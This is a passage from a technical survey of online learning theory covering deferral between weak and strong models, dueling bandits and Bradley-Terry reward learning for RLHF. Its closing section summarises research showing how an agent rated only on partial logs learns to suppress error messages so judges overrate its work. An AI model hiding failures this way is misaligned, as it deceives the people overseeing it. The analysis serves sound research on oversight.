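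The effective width W determines the rate. Its definition uses trees of questions in which the adversary can choose either label at every node and still be consistent with some rule in the class. In a tree of width w, each path ends once it contains w labels of 1, where 1 means that deferring was right. W is the smallest w for which these trees can't be arbitrarily deep. Up to constant factors, the number of mistakes is the larger of √((W − 1)T) and 1. W is 2 when the weak model fails on exactly one kind of question, and 1 for any finite class of rules.

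If no rule in the class is perfect, the learner's regret against the best one lies between √(DT/8) and 3√(DT log T). D is the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner with full information when some rule is perfect. This regret result answered a question that Long and colleagues had left open. Nearly all earlier algorithms for apple tasting relied on random choices. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2025) proved that if some rule is perfect, a deterministic learner can succeed on every class that a randomised one can. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) reports that the two kinds of learner differ by a factor of √(log T).

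Devale and colleagues also let the learner choose the order of the questions. This suits an audit of stored cases better than live traffic. Their example is a company that already has all its job applications and decides whom to interview next. For n cases and a perfect rule, the number of mistakes can be constant, grow without limit but no faster than log n, grow as √n up to logarithmic factors, or grow as n.

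The next table compares the settings. The entries for the particular examples are short derivations from the theorems, and they ignore logarithmic factors.

| The weak model is wrong on | Full information | Apple tasting, adversary picks the order | Apple tasting, learner picks the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| all kinds of question but one | constant | constant | constant |
| exactly one kind of question | constant | √T | √n |
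| all questions above some difficulty | T | T | constant |
| any set of questions, with no pattern | T | T | n |

Letting the learner choose the order of the questions helps most in the third row. If difficulty is a number the learner can see, an adversary can keep placing the next question in the middle of the range that is still uncertain. A learner that picks the order can start with the hardest question and work down, deferring on each one until the models first agree. It can then give the weak model's answer to all the easier questions, so it defers needlessly only once.

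The order doesn't help with an isolated failure, because the learner still has to test every kind of question. Devale and colleagues measure this obstacle with the ∅-centred star number, which they take from earlier work. This is the size of the largest set of questions on which the weak model might be right every time, or might be wrong on any one question and right on the rest. If such sets can be arbitrarily large, the number of mistakes grows at least as fast as √n, up to logarithmic factors.

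### Using context to decide when to defer

Real errors usually fall between these extremes, because the features of a question make an error more or less likely but don't determine whether one occurs. Contextual partial monitoring covers this case. In October 2026, Balagopalan and colleagues introduced an algorithm for it, E2D.PMSIDE, that can use almost any kind of regression model. Each round has five steps.

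1. The learner receives a context x, such as features of the question and of the weak model's answer.
2. A regression model, fitted to past contexts, actions and symbols, estimates the distribution of outcomes for x.
3. The learner multiplies this estimate by L to get an estimated loss for each action.
4. An exploration rule converts the estimated losses into probabilities, and the learner draws its action from them.
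5. The learner sees the symbol and adds it to the data.

The regression model has to predict only the symbols accurately, because in a globally observable game the symbol frequencies determine the loss differences.

For the fourth step, Balagopalan and colleagues replace the optimisation problem behind the decision-estimation coefficient with a simpler two-term objective. The first term is the estimated loss of the chosen probabilities compared with the best alternative. The second, coverage, measures how far the learner could misjudge a loss difference without the symbols revealing the mistake. They prove that two short formulas keep this objective small.

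In globally observable games, the learner uses an ε-greedy strategy. It plays the action with the lowest estimated loss with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the k actions uniformly at random. It must keep playing all k because a witness function may depend on feedback from any of them. Regret is of order T^(2/3).

For locally observable games, the learner uses inverse gap weighting, a rule from contextual bandits. It plays each action a that doesn't look best with probability

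P_a = 1 / (k + κ · gap_a)

where gap_a is the action's estimated extra loss and κ controls how quickly exploration declines as the gap widens. The remaining probability goes to the action that looks best. For a routing game with ℓ = 2.5 and κ = √T, where T = 12,648, the probabilities are:

| Estimated chance of error | Gap between the actions | Probability of deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.875 | 1.0% |
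| 0.20 | 0.5 | 1.7% |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 3.3% |
| 0.39 | 0.025 | 21% |
| 0.41 | 0.025 | 79% |
| 0.60 | 0.5 | 98% |

The learner explores most when the two actions are hardest to separate and a wrong choice adds the least regret. An ε-greedy learner, by contrast, would defer just as often at an estimate of 0.05 as at 0.39. The estimated regret from exploring in a round is the estimated gap between the actions times the probability of exploring, which for two actions is below 1/κ. Over T rounds this adds up to at most T/κ, or √T when κ = √T.

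In games with more actions, the learner compares actions that are not neighbours through a chain of actions with falling estimated loss. Under inverse gap weighting, it plays each action in the chain at least as often as the one before, so it gets plenty of feedback for the comparison. Regret is of order √T.

Both guarantees require that the regression model can represent the true relation between context and outcome. If the weak model fails on a topic that the features don't capture, the guarantees no longer hold. L also has to be the same for every context, so a wrong medical answer is penalized no more than a wrong film recommendation. Balagopalan and colleagues leave losses that vary with context to future work. They also give a version for contexts drawn independently from one distribution, which refits its model only about log T times instead of after every round.

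### Earlier algorithms for games with context

The main predecessor is CBPSide, which Bartók and Szepesvári published in 2012. It extends CBP, which Bartók and colleagues designed for games without context. CBPSide computes a confidence interval for each loss difference and gathers feedback until the interval shows which action is better. In the routing game, this means deferring whenever the interval for the chance of error extends above 1/ℓ. CBPSide relies on generalised linear models, such as logistic regression, and covers only easy games.

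Heuillet and colleagues extended CBPSide to hard games and introduced a randomised version, RandCBPSide*. This version draws the width of each confidence interval at random instead of always using the widest value the proof allows. The random width never exceeds the fixed one, so the randomised version tends to settle comparisons sooner.

Grant and Leslie instead used Thompson sampling, with plausible parameter settings of a logistic model as the hypotheses. The method works in apple tasting, unlike in the game with a fee for seeing rewards, because some settings make an error likely enough that deferring is the best action.

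For d features, Grant and Leslie prove a regret bound of order √(dT log T), compared with d² log(T) √T for CBPSide. With 138 features, d² is about 1,600 times √d. However, their bound applies to regret averaged over problems drawn from the learner's prior beliefs, while the CBPSide bound holds for every problem in its class.

| Algorithm | How it explores | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| CBPSide | acts on confidence intervals | √T in easy games |
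| RandCBPSide* | acts on intervals of random width | √T in easy games, T^(2/3) in hard ones |
| Thompson sampling | acts on one randomly drawn hypothesis | √T in apple tasting, on average over the prior |
| E2D.PMSIDE with inverse gap weighting | explores less as the gap grows | √T in easy games |
| E2D.PMSIDE with ε-greedy | takes random actions at a fixed rate | T^(2/3) in globally observable games |

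*Efficient Algorithms for Contextual Apple Tasting with Log-Loss* (2026) applies both approaches to apple tasting alone, with one algorithm based on confidence bounds and another on a regression model.

### Routing yes/no questions

Balagopalan and colleagues tested inverse gap weighting on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. The weak model was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and the strong one was Llama-2-13B-Chat. Both models had given readable answers to 12,648 of the 12,697 questions. The context consisted of 138 numbers: 10 measures of the weak model's uncertainty, 64 that summarised its internal state and 64 that summarised the question. The researchers tried nine error costs from 1.8 to 3.3, which put the threshold for deferring at 0.56 down to 0.30, and ran each method on 20 random orderings of the questions.

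They tested two versions of their algorithm, one using logistic regression and the other using boosted decision trees, which can capture nonlinear patterns. Both had a lower average total cost than CBPSide. The version with decision trees also beat PG-TS, a practical approximation of Thompson sampling, and offered the best balance between deferring rarely and matching the strong model's answers.

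Explore-then-commit, a much simpler method, was competitive. It defers during an initial period, fits a model to the results and never updates it. Its regret grows as T^(2/3), which is worse than √T in the long run, but with only 12,648 questions and 138 features, the difference had little time to appear. For this T, T^(2/3) is 543 and √T is 112, a ratio of less than five, which constant factors can easily outweigh.

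The experimenters also tuned every method with hindsight. For each error cost, they tried five settings of a multiplier that controls exploration and kept the one with the lowest average cost on the same 20 orderings used for the comparison, which they call "exploratory tuned". This doesn't obviously favour any one learning method, since all of them had the same advantage, but a deployed system would need a setting chosen in advance and would probably do worse. The 20 orderings also contain the same questions, so the spread in results measures the effect of order, not how the methods would do on new questions.

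### A synthetic spam filter

The second experiment used the spam-filter game, with ten random numbers between 0 and 1 as the context of each message. It used 3,000 rounds, 20 random seeds and five penalties for asking, from 0.1 to 0.45. The experimenters excluded 0.5 because asking then becomes a degenerate action, which their proof doesn't cover. They again tuned each method with hindsight.

Inverse gap weighting beat CBPSide and explore-then-commit at every price. RandCBPSide performed about as well as inverse gap weighting, losing to it only at some prices, but it needed more computation.

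Balagopalan and colleagues describe the labels as coming from a logistic model, but in their detailed specification a message's label depends only on whether a weighted average of its ten numbers reaches 0.5. Those numbers determine the label, so the best policy never asks. The experiment therefore tests how efficiently each method learns a fixed rule, but not whether it can recognise messages that will always be uncertain and keep asking about them.

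### When the strong model is wrong

In the routing experiment, an error means a disagreement with Llama-2-13B-Chat. BoolQ includes correct answers for its training and validation questions, but Balagopalan and colleagues did not use them to decide whether the weak model was right. *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering* (2024) counts 12,697 of these questions, the same number as in the routing experiment.

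The strong model is often wrong on such questions. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the 13-billion-parameter model answered 81.7% of BoolQ questions correctly, and even the 70-billion-parameter model reached 85.0%. Both scores are from before chat training, so the chat model's accuracy may differ.

The effect on routing follows from a short derivation. On a yes/no question, the two models disagree exactly when one of them is wrong. The rate of disagreement therefore includes the cases in which the weak model was right and deferring replaced a right answer with a wrong one. If b is the probability of such a case, then

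disagreement rate = (weak error rate − strong error rate) + 2b

Deferring is worthwhile only if the difference in error rates exceeds 1/ℓ, but the system defers when the disagreement rate exceeds 1/ℓ. It therefore defers too often whenever b is large enough to matter.

Suppose the weak model is wrong on 40% of some type of question, the strong model is wrong on 18.3%, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 43.7% of these questions, so at ℓ = 2.5 the system defers. Deferring lowers the expected cost of errors from 1.00 to 0.46, but this saving of 0.54 is less than the fee of 1. If the strong model's error rate were 18.3% on every type of question, even a weak model that guessed at random would be only 31.7 percentage points worse. Deferring would then be worth the fee only at the two highest of the nine error costs, 3.2 and 3.3. In practice the strong model's errors probably cluster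 on difficult questions, which would make deferring more worthwhile on easier ones.

More data can't correct this, as writing out the full game for ℓ = 2.5 shows.

| Outcome | Loss from serving | Loss from deferring | Symbol after deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 0 | 1 | "agree" |
| Only the weak model wrong | 2.5 | 1 | "disagree" |
| Only the strong model wrong | 0 | 3.5 | "disagree" |
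| Both models wrong | 2.5 | 3.5 | "agree" |

A witness function would have to give "disagree" the value 1.5 when the weak model is wrong and −3.5 when the strong model is wrong. A function can't give one symbol two values, so no witness function exists and the game is hopeless. The √T rate for routing therefore depends on the assumption that the strong model is right.

A designer who can bound the strong model's error rate can still sometimes tell whether serving or deferring is better. If that rate is at most 18.3% on every type of question, b is at most 0.183. At ℓ = 2.5, serving is then certainly better when the disagreement rate is below 0.4, and deferring is certainly better when it is above 0.4 + 2 × 0.183 = 0.766. Between those two figures, the designer can't tell from the feedback which is better.

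Occasional checks against the correct answer make the problem learnable again. Suppose the system can defer and have the strong answer checked afterwards. This action distinguishes all four outcomes, so the game becomes globally observable. But it always incurs more loss than deferring without a check, so it is dominated. The game is then hard, with regret of order T^(2/3), for the same reason as when an agent must incur extra loss to see the reward of an action it has already taken.

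## Learning a reward from comparisons

People find it hard to score a summary or a piece of advice consistently, but they can usually say which of two versions is better. Developers therefore fit a reward model to people's comparisons, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

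### Turning votes into rewards

Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(x, y) is the reward of answer y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers y to another answer y′ is

P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), where g = r(x, y) − r(x, y′)

A gap g of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 4 gives 98%.

The developer picks the reward function that makes the collected votes most probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is logistic regression on reward differences. If 73% of raters prefer A to B, A's fitted reward is about 1 higher than B's. If 73% also prefer B to C, A's reward is about 2 higher than C's, and the model predicts that 88% would prefer A to C, even if nobody has compared the two.

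The next stage trains the language model to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the language model as it was before this stage.

### The game with two options

Dueling bandits are the online form of the problem. In each round, the learner picks two options, receives the average of their values and sees only which one won. Gajane and Urvoy (2015), in *Utility-based Dueling Bandits as a Partial Monitoring Game*, wrote out the case in which every value is 0 or 1. With two options, and with loss defined as 1 minus the average value, the game is:

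| Action | Both good | Only A good | Only B good | Neither good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show A twice | 0, tie | 0, tie | 1, tie | 1, tie |
| Show A and B | 0, tie | 0.5, A wins | 0.5, B wins | 1, tie |
| Show B twice | 0, tie | 1, tie | 0, tie | 1, tie |

Showing A twice amounts to committing to A. It is optimal when "only A good" is at least as common as "only B good", and showing B twice is optimal in the opposite case, so these two actions are neighbours. The loss from showing A and B is always the average of the losses from the other two actions, so this action is degenerate and is optimal only when the two outcomes are equally common.

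Gajane and Urvoy's proof that the game is easy uses one identity. When values are 0 or 1,

value of A − value of B = [A wins] − [B wins]

where a bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. In the two columns with ties, both sides are 0. In the other two, both sides are 1 or both are −1. The witness function for the loss of A minus the loss of B therefore assigns −1 to "A wins", 1 to "B wins" and 0 to everything else. It uses only the action of showing both options, which is optimal wherever A and B are both optimal. The game is locally observable, and regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

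The argument extends to any number of options. The pairs (i, k) and (j, k) differ in average value by half the difference between i and j, and a duel between i and j reveals that difference. For two pairs that share no option, the proof swaps one option at a time. Gajane and Urvoy relied on the 2014 classification, which leaves out degenerate games, but the complete theorem of 2018 covers this game.

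### How regret depends on the number of options

A general partial monitoring algorithm treats every pair as a separate action. K options give K(K + 1)/2 pairs, or 5,050 for a hundred options. The best guarantee Gajane and Urvoy found for such algorithms is of order K√T. *A Relative Exponential Weighing Algorithm for Adversarial Utility-based Dueling Bandits* (Gajane, Urvoy and Clérot, 2015) presents REX3, which improves on this guarantee by keeping one weight per option instead of one per pair.

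In each round, REX3 draws two options independently from the same distribution. It raises the winner's weight and lowers the loser's, with a larger change for an option it was unlikely to draw. An option's expected update is proportional to its value minus the average value of the learner's choices, so the learner never needs to know an absolute value. Comparing against a fixed reference option would also work, but the learner would have to keep showing that option, and a poor one would add regret every time.

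REX3 has regret of order √(K ln K · T), and no algorithm can do better than order √(KT). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and the logarithmic factors in T, this gives:

| Options K | General algorithms, K√T | REX3, √(K ln K · T) | Lower bound, √(KT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 4,800 | 3,200 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 21,500 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 83,100 | 31,600 |

With a thousand options, the general guarantee is no better than the trivial one, while REX3's rate is close to an ordinary bandit learner's.

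Unlike an ordinary bandit learner, a dueling bandit learner that is confident in one option has to compare it with itself to keep regret low, and that comparison provides no information. Gajane and colleagues tested REX3 on preferences derived from search-engine data, with up to 136 ranking functions as the options. It did especially well in short runs and with many options. In long runs, algorithms that assume fixed preferences had lower regret, because REX3 kept exploring in case the preferences changed.

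### Small wins and large wins

The identity behind the proof fails if a value can lie between 0 and 1. Suppose A beats B in 60% of rounds and B beats A in the rest. If A wins by ½ to 0 and B wins by 1 to 0, A's average value is 0.3 and B's is 0.4. If A instead wins by 1 to 0, its average is 0.6 and it is better than B. The votes are the same in both cases, so no witness function exists and the game is hopeless. This is a short derivation, not a published theorem. REX3's guarantee avoids this problem because it requires the feedback to be the difference between the two values, which for values of 0 and 1 is the same as win, tie or loss.

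Papers on language models reach similar conclusions. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no method using only rankings of answers can always select the best available model, because rankings don't show whether a gain on one prompt outweighs a loss on another. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) assumes the learner can request unlimited, error-free comparisons during training, so the limits it finds don't come from noise or a shortage of labels.

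The Bradley-Terry model estimates how much better one answer is than another by assuming that raters are inconsistent in a known way. Under this assumption, a 73% majority means a reward gap of 1 and an 88% majority a gap of 2. If raters always agreed, a slightly better answer would win as many votes as a much better one, so the votes would give no information about the size of the gap. The estimated gaps therefore depend on the assumed form of the inconsistency.

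### The missing zero point

Comparisons also don't show whether any option is good enough. All duels are ties whether every option is good or every option is bad. The same holds for Bradley-Terry rewards, because adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the predicted votes unchanged. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) states that pairwise data determine a reward only up to an additive constant. That constant can differ between prompts, so rewards of 3 for a medical answer and 1 for a poem don't show that the medical answer is better.

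This does no harm if the system only chooses among answers, but it matters once the system can also decline to act, for instance by handing the case to a person. The following results are short derivations, not published theorems. If we add to the two-option game an action "decline" with a known loss of 0.5 and no feedback, giving A loses 0.5 less than declining when both options are good and 0.5 more when neither is. Both cases produce only ties, so no witness function can recover both differences from the feedback, and the game is hopeless. A learner that sees only ties and declines with probability q loses on average 0.5q more per round than the best action if all options are good, and 0.5(1 − q) more if all are bad. One of these is at least 0.25, or 250,000 over a million rounds. Gajane and Urvoy used the same two outcomes, all good and all bad, to show that no combination of duel results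 can recover the value of an option.

Letting the person compare an answer with declining to answer makes the game learnable. The system might show a customer a draft reply next to an offer to call a human agent, and record which one the customer picks.

| Action | A is good | A is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Give A | loss 0, sees nothing | loss 1, sees nothing |
| Decline | loss 0.5, sees nothing | loss 0.5, sees nothing |
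| Show A and the offer to decline | loss 0.25, "A wins" | loss 0.75, "declining wins" |

The witness function for the loss of giving A minus the loss of declining assigns −0.5 to "A wins" and 0.5 to "declining wins". The loss of showing both is the average of the other two actions' losses, so showing both is optimal wherever those two tie, and the game is easy again. If the comparison is instead a separate task that always adds to the loss, the game is hard, like the game in which an agent must incur a loss to see its reward.

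The designer must also know how bad declining is. Suppose A is good half the time. Giving A is then better than declining if declining has a loss of 0.6 and worse if it has a loss of 0.4, but the votes are the same in both cases.

*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) builds this repair into a reward model by adding an outside option to the comparisons. The reward of an answer becomes the log-odds that a person picks it over the outside option, so a positive reward means the answer is acceptable. The outside option has to appear in the comparisons because, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) notes, Bradley-Terry scores require a chain of comparisons linking every item to every other.

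### When the zero point moves

Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models, has a button for "both are bad". In the two-option game, such a button splits the tie into two symbols, one for "both good" and one for "both bad". Showing A twice then reveals whether A is good, so the learner can compare A with declining without showing B, which makes the game with the option to decline easy. If people can use the button only when they see two different answers, the game is hard, because the learner has to show B to find out whether A is better than declining, even when B is much worse than both.

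Whether people vote "both are bad" also depends on a standard that can change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. On average, 17.1% of these votes were "both are bad", and the share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month within a given pair. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, so people became harder to satisfy without changing their minds about which model was better.

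Chen and colleagues also found the rise when they followed individual voters over time, although they identified voters by network address, which several people can share. Their data don't show whether voters raised their standards or read more closely. Either way, a reward model whose zero point was set from 2023 votes would score as acceptable some answers that people rejected a year later. Fixed reference pairs can correct for most of the change. Adjusting each model's votes by the monthly shifts on other models' pairs reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

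### Labelling once and then deploying

A learner in a dueling bandit receives comparisons for as long as it runs. A developer might instead collect m comparisons, fit a reward model once and deploy a system that receives no more. The loss from doing this follows from a short derivation, not a published theorem.

The trade-off is the same as for an agent that pays to see its rewards for a while and then stops. Each comparison loses up to a constant amount, because of the rater's time or because one of the answers shown was poor, and the errors left after m comparisons add about T/√m over the deployment. Ignoring constants, the total is

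m + T/√m

which is smallest near m = T^(2/3), where both terms are of order T^(2/3). The game is easy, but the developer plays it at the rate of a hard one.

| Rounds T | Learning throughout, √T | Labelling once, T^(2/3) | Share of rounds with a label when labelling once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 460 | 4.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 31,600 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

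A developer who doesn't increase m with expected use loses even more. With 10,000 comparisons and a billion rounds, the loss is about 10 million.

The derivation assumes that the developer fixes m before seeing any votes. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) describes algorithms that explore until they have found the best option with probability at least 1 − 1/T and then commit to it. If two options differ by δ, this takes about (log T)/δ² duels, each of which loses δ/2. The worst total over all values of δ is then about √(T log T). A separate labelling phase can therefore achieve the easy rate if its length depends on how close the options turn out to be. This works only if a duel between two nearly equal options loses almost nothing. If every label loses a fixed amount, the best possible rate is T^(2/3).

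The most important assumption is that nothing changes between labelling and deployment. Suppose 2% of the questions in deployment concern a topic missing from the comparisons, and the system picks the worse of two answers on half of them, losing 1 each time. This adds 0.01 per round, or 10,000 over a million rounds, as much as all the other losses together. Over a billion rounds it adds 10 million, ten times as much as the rest, and more labels on the old topics don't reduce it.

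Training on a reward model also shifts the language model's answers towards those with the highest predicted rewards, which may be unlike any that raters compared. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if all the rejected answers were obviously bad, the reward model may learn about format or refusals but not about subtle factual errors. The penalty for moving away from the reference model limits this shift, but it also limits how much the system can improve.

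Real development often falls between the two extremes. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) lists Claude and the Llama series among the systems whose developers collected comparisons in several rounds and updated the model between rounds. According to the paper, these rounds usually rely on the model's randomness to produce informative answers, which wastes labels.

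### Regret bounds for online RLHF

Recent theory gives rates for the online version that look even better than √T. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that regret grows only as log T if the objective includes the penalty for leaving the reference model. Their learner acts on its current estimates without deliberately exploring. All answers continue to appear in comparisons because the penalty keeps each answer's probability at or above e^(−η) times its probability under the reference model, where a larger η means a weaker penalty.

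A rough calculation explains the logarithm. With the penalty, the best policy changes smoothly with the rewards, so an error of ε in the rewards lowers the objective by about ε². After t comparisons, ε² is about 1/t, so the losses over T comparisons add up to about log T.

Two features of the setting limit how well this rate applies to a deployed system. The bound contains a factor of e^η, which is about 22,000 at η = 10, so the bound loosens quickly as the penalty weakens. Wu and colleagues also draw the second answer in each comparison from the reference model and don't count that answer toward the regret. If users saw both answers and both counted, as in a dueling bandit, the reference model's shortfall would add a constant amount each round, and regret would grow linearly in T. The result therefore suits comparisons by paid raters better than comparisons by users. *A Theoretical Framework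 for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* shows a related problem in a model where a person's hidden internal state affects their feedback. A naive conversion of votes into numerical rewards fails to keep dueling regret below order T in that model, but the paper constructs one that does.

Large reward gaps are also hard to measure. At a gap of 10, only about one vote in 22,000 goes to the worse answer, so a learner needs an enormous number of votes, and earlier regret bounds grew exponentially with the largest possible reward. Later work measures regret in win probabilities instead, which barely differ between a gap of 10 and a gap of 12. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure. Its algorithm represents each pair of answers as a list of features and gives a bonus to answers whose pairs differ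 from those in past comparisons. Its regret bound tightens when the comparisons cover the feature space well. However, the theoretical width of its confidence intervals can still grow exponentially with the scale of the rewards.

### Choosing which pairs to ask about

The largest reported saving in labels comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that compared several ways of training a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model. The offline method collected all its comparisons on the original model's answers, fitted a reward model and then trained the language model, much like labelling once and deploying. The best method updated both models after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt, the current model generated sixteen answers, and an ensemble of 100 small networks predicted the vote for each pair. The method then selected the pair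 on which the networks' predictions varied most for labelling.

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched what the offline method achieved with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons, but that figure extrapolates a fitted curve well beyond their data. The votes came from a simulator, a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro that follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and the same simulator judged the final results. The experiment therefore shows how much careful querying can reduce the number of comparisons needed when the formula holds, but it doesn't test the method on real voters who depart from it.

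*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected answers to each prompt from 30 open-weight models and compared rules for choosing which two answers to label. A large language model supplied the labels in place of people. The table gives the gain over the starting model, first averaged over four benchmarks after training the language model directly on the comparisons, then on a benchmark for reward models.

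| How the rule chooses a pair | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Double Thompson sampling: the best answer under each of two plausible reward functions | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB: a strong answer and its closest rival | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| InfoMax: the pair with the most uncertain vote | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DRTS: the best answer under one plausible reward function and the worst under another | +0.127 | +0.312 |
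| DeltaUCB: the pair with the largest plausible gap | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB come from the dueling bandit literature and have regret guarantees, yet both did worse than random choice. They found good answers, as their guarantees imply, but then compared these with each other, and the language model learned little from such pairs. Showing a bad answer does no harm when a rater sees the answers before any user does, so regret is the wrong score for choosing pairs in that setting. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons gave better language models than 60,000 random ones. The reduction was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 comparisons to match training on the full set.

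Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, recommend nearly the opposite, asking about pairs that are close to a tie. They want the reward model to order every pair correctly, so a pair needs more labels only while the confidence interval for its reward gap includes zero. They prove the first bound on the number of labels that adapts to the difficulty of each problem, and a lower bound that matches its main term up to a factor that depends on the gap sizes.

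These recommendations conflict mainly because they serve different goals. Finding the winner of a pair that splits 51 to 49 takes about 10,000 votes, while a pair that splits 73 to 27 needs about 20. Zhao and Jun count a mistake on either pair equally. If the goal is to minimize regret, confusing two nearly equal answers does almost no harm, so those 10,000 votes are rarely worth collecting. Experiments also conflict on whether to ask about the most uncertain vote, which worked well for Asghari and colleagues but badly for the language models of Melikidze and colleagues. The two teams differed in where the answers came from, how they trained the language model and who judged, so it isn't clear which difference was responsible.

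### Where the Bradley-Terry model fails

The formula can fail even when every rater knows all the relevant facts about both answers, for example when the answers resemble each other. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested the formula on 1.8 million Arena votes, using one score per model. Based on results against shared opponents, the larger version of Llama 3 should have beaten the smaller one in 60.3% of decisive votes, but it won 64.7%. Across versions of the same model, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as the scores implied, which turns a predicted win rate of 70% into 76%. The multiplier was 1.26 for different sizes of the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company.

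This is probably because similar answers share most of their features, so matters of taste cancel out and the vote depends on the few details that differ. The effect for versions falls from 1.37 to 1.21 when the analysis keeps ties. Reward models often learn from two answers by the same language model, which are especially similar. If the effect carries over, the fit will exaggerate the gaps between such answers. Bakshi and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, because Arena scores a model across many prompts, while a reward model scores one answer to one prompt.

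Disagreement between raters causes a different failure. If a third of raters rank three answers A > B > C, a third rank them B > C > A, and a third rank them C > A > B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists such cycles and differences between annotators among the ways real preferences violate the model.

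Even without a cycle, the fitted order can depend on which answers are in the data. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites an earlier result that the Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their Borda count, which is their average share of votes against all the others. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C and 40% rank them in the order B, C, A. A gets 60% of the votes against each of the other two. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so a fit to equal numbers of each comparison ranks B first. Without C in the data, A would come first. The rule for choosing which pairs to label can therefore change which answer the reward model ranks first, even with unlimited votes.

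A Bradley-Terry fit can reverse a preference between groups of answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four answers in two groups. The average log-odds of the true votes favour one group, but the best fit gives that group the lower average reward.

More pairwise comparisons don't reveal which raters disagree with each other. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that identifying the different types of rater requires rankings of three or more answers. In the example with the cycle, one full ranking from each rater would reveal the three groups. The pairwise totals wouldn't, because they would look the same if every rater had voted at random with two-to-one odds.

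## Judges who see only part of what happened

People who compare two chatbot answers can read both in full, but people who supervise an AI agent often see much less of what it did. The agent may run hundreds of commands and edit files in the background while the person rating it sees only a log or a summary. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what a system learns when judges compare such partial records and rely on their beliefs about what they didn't see.

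### Rating a log instead of the work

In their model, the agent passes through a sequence s of states, each with a reward, and the sum of these rewards is the return G(s). A high return corresponds to a low loss. The judge sees only an observation o, such as a log, and has a belief B(s | o), which gives a probability to every sequence that might lie behind the log. The judge values the log at its expected return under that belief:

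(B·G)(o) = Σ_s B(s | o) · G(s)

The judge chooses between two logs according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with these expected returns as the rewards. The learner runs ordinary RLHF, which assumes that the judge saw everything, so it assigns each sequence the judge's expected return for its log. If each sequence always produces the same log and comparisons are unlimited, the learner ends up with the policy that has the highest judged return, which may not have the highest true return.

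One of their examples is an agent that sets up software. It has installed graphics drivers, worth 1, and can now try to install CUDA, a toolkit that runs on them. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, but a hidden failure subtracts 6 because the user would rather know. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, either the agent stopped after the drivers or it hid a failure. Let h be the probability that the judge assigns to a hidden failure.

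Suppose half of all attempts succeed and h is 0.5. A visible failure has a return of 1 − 5 = −4. The judge values a silent log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. Hiding a failure therefore lowers its actual return by 1 but raises the judge's estimate of it by 2. The table gives expected returns for this case and for one where only 10% of attempts succeed and h is 0.9.

| After installing the drivers | True return, 50% success | Judged return, h = 0.5 | True return, 10% success | Judged return, h = 0.9 |
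|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

The agent learns to hide its errors when an installation is as likely to succeed as to fail. If the installation will probably fail, the agent should stop, but stopping leaves no output in the log, and a suspicious judge takes that for a cover-up. The agent therefore learns to attempt the installation anyway, with full logging.

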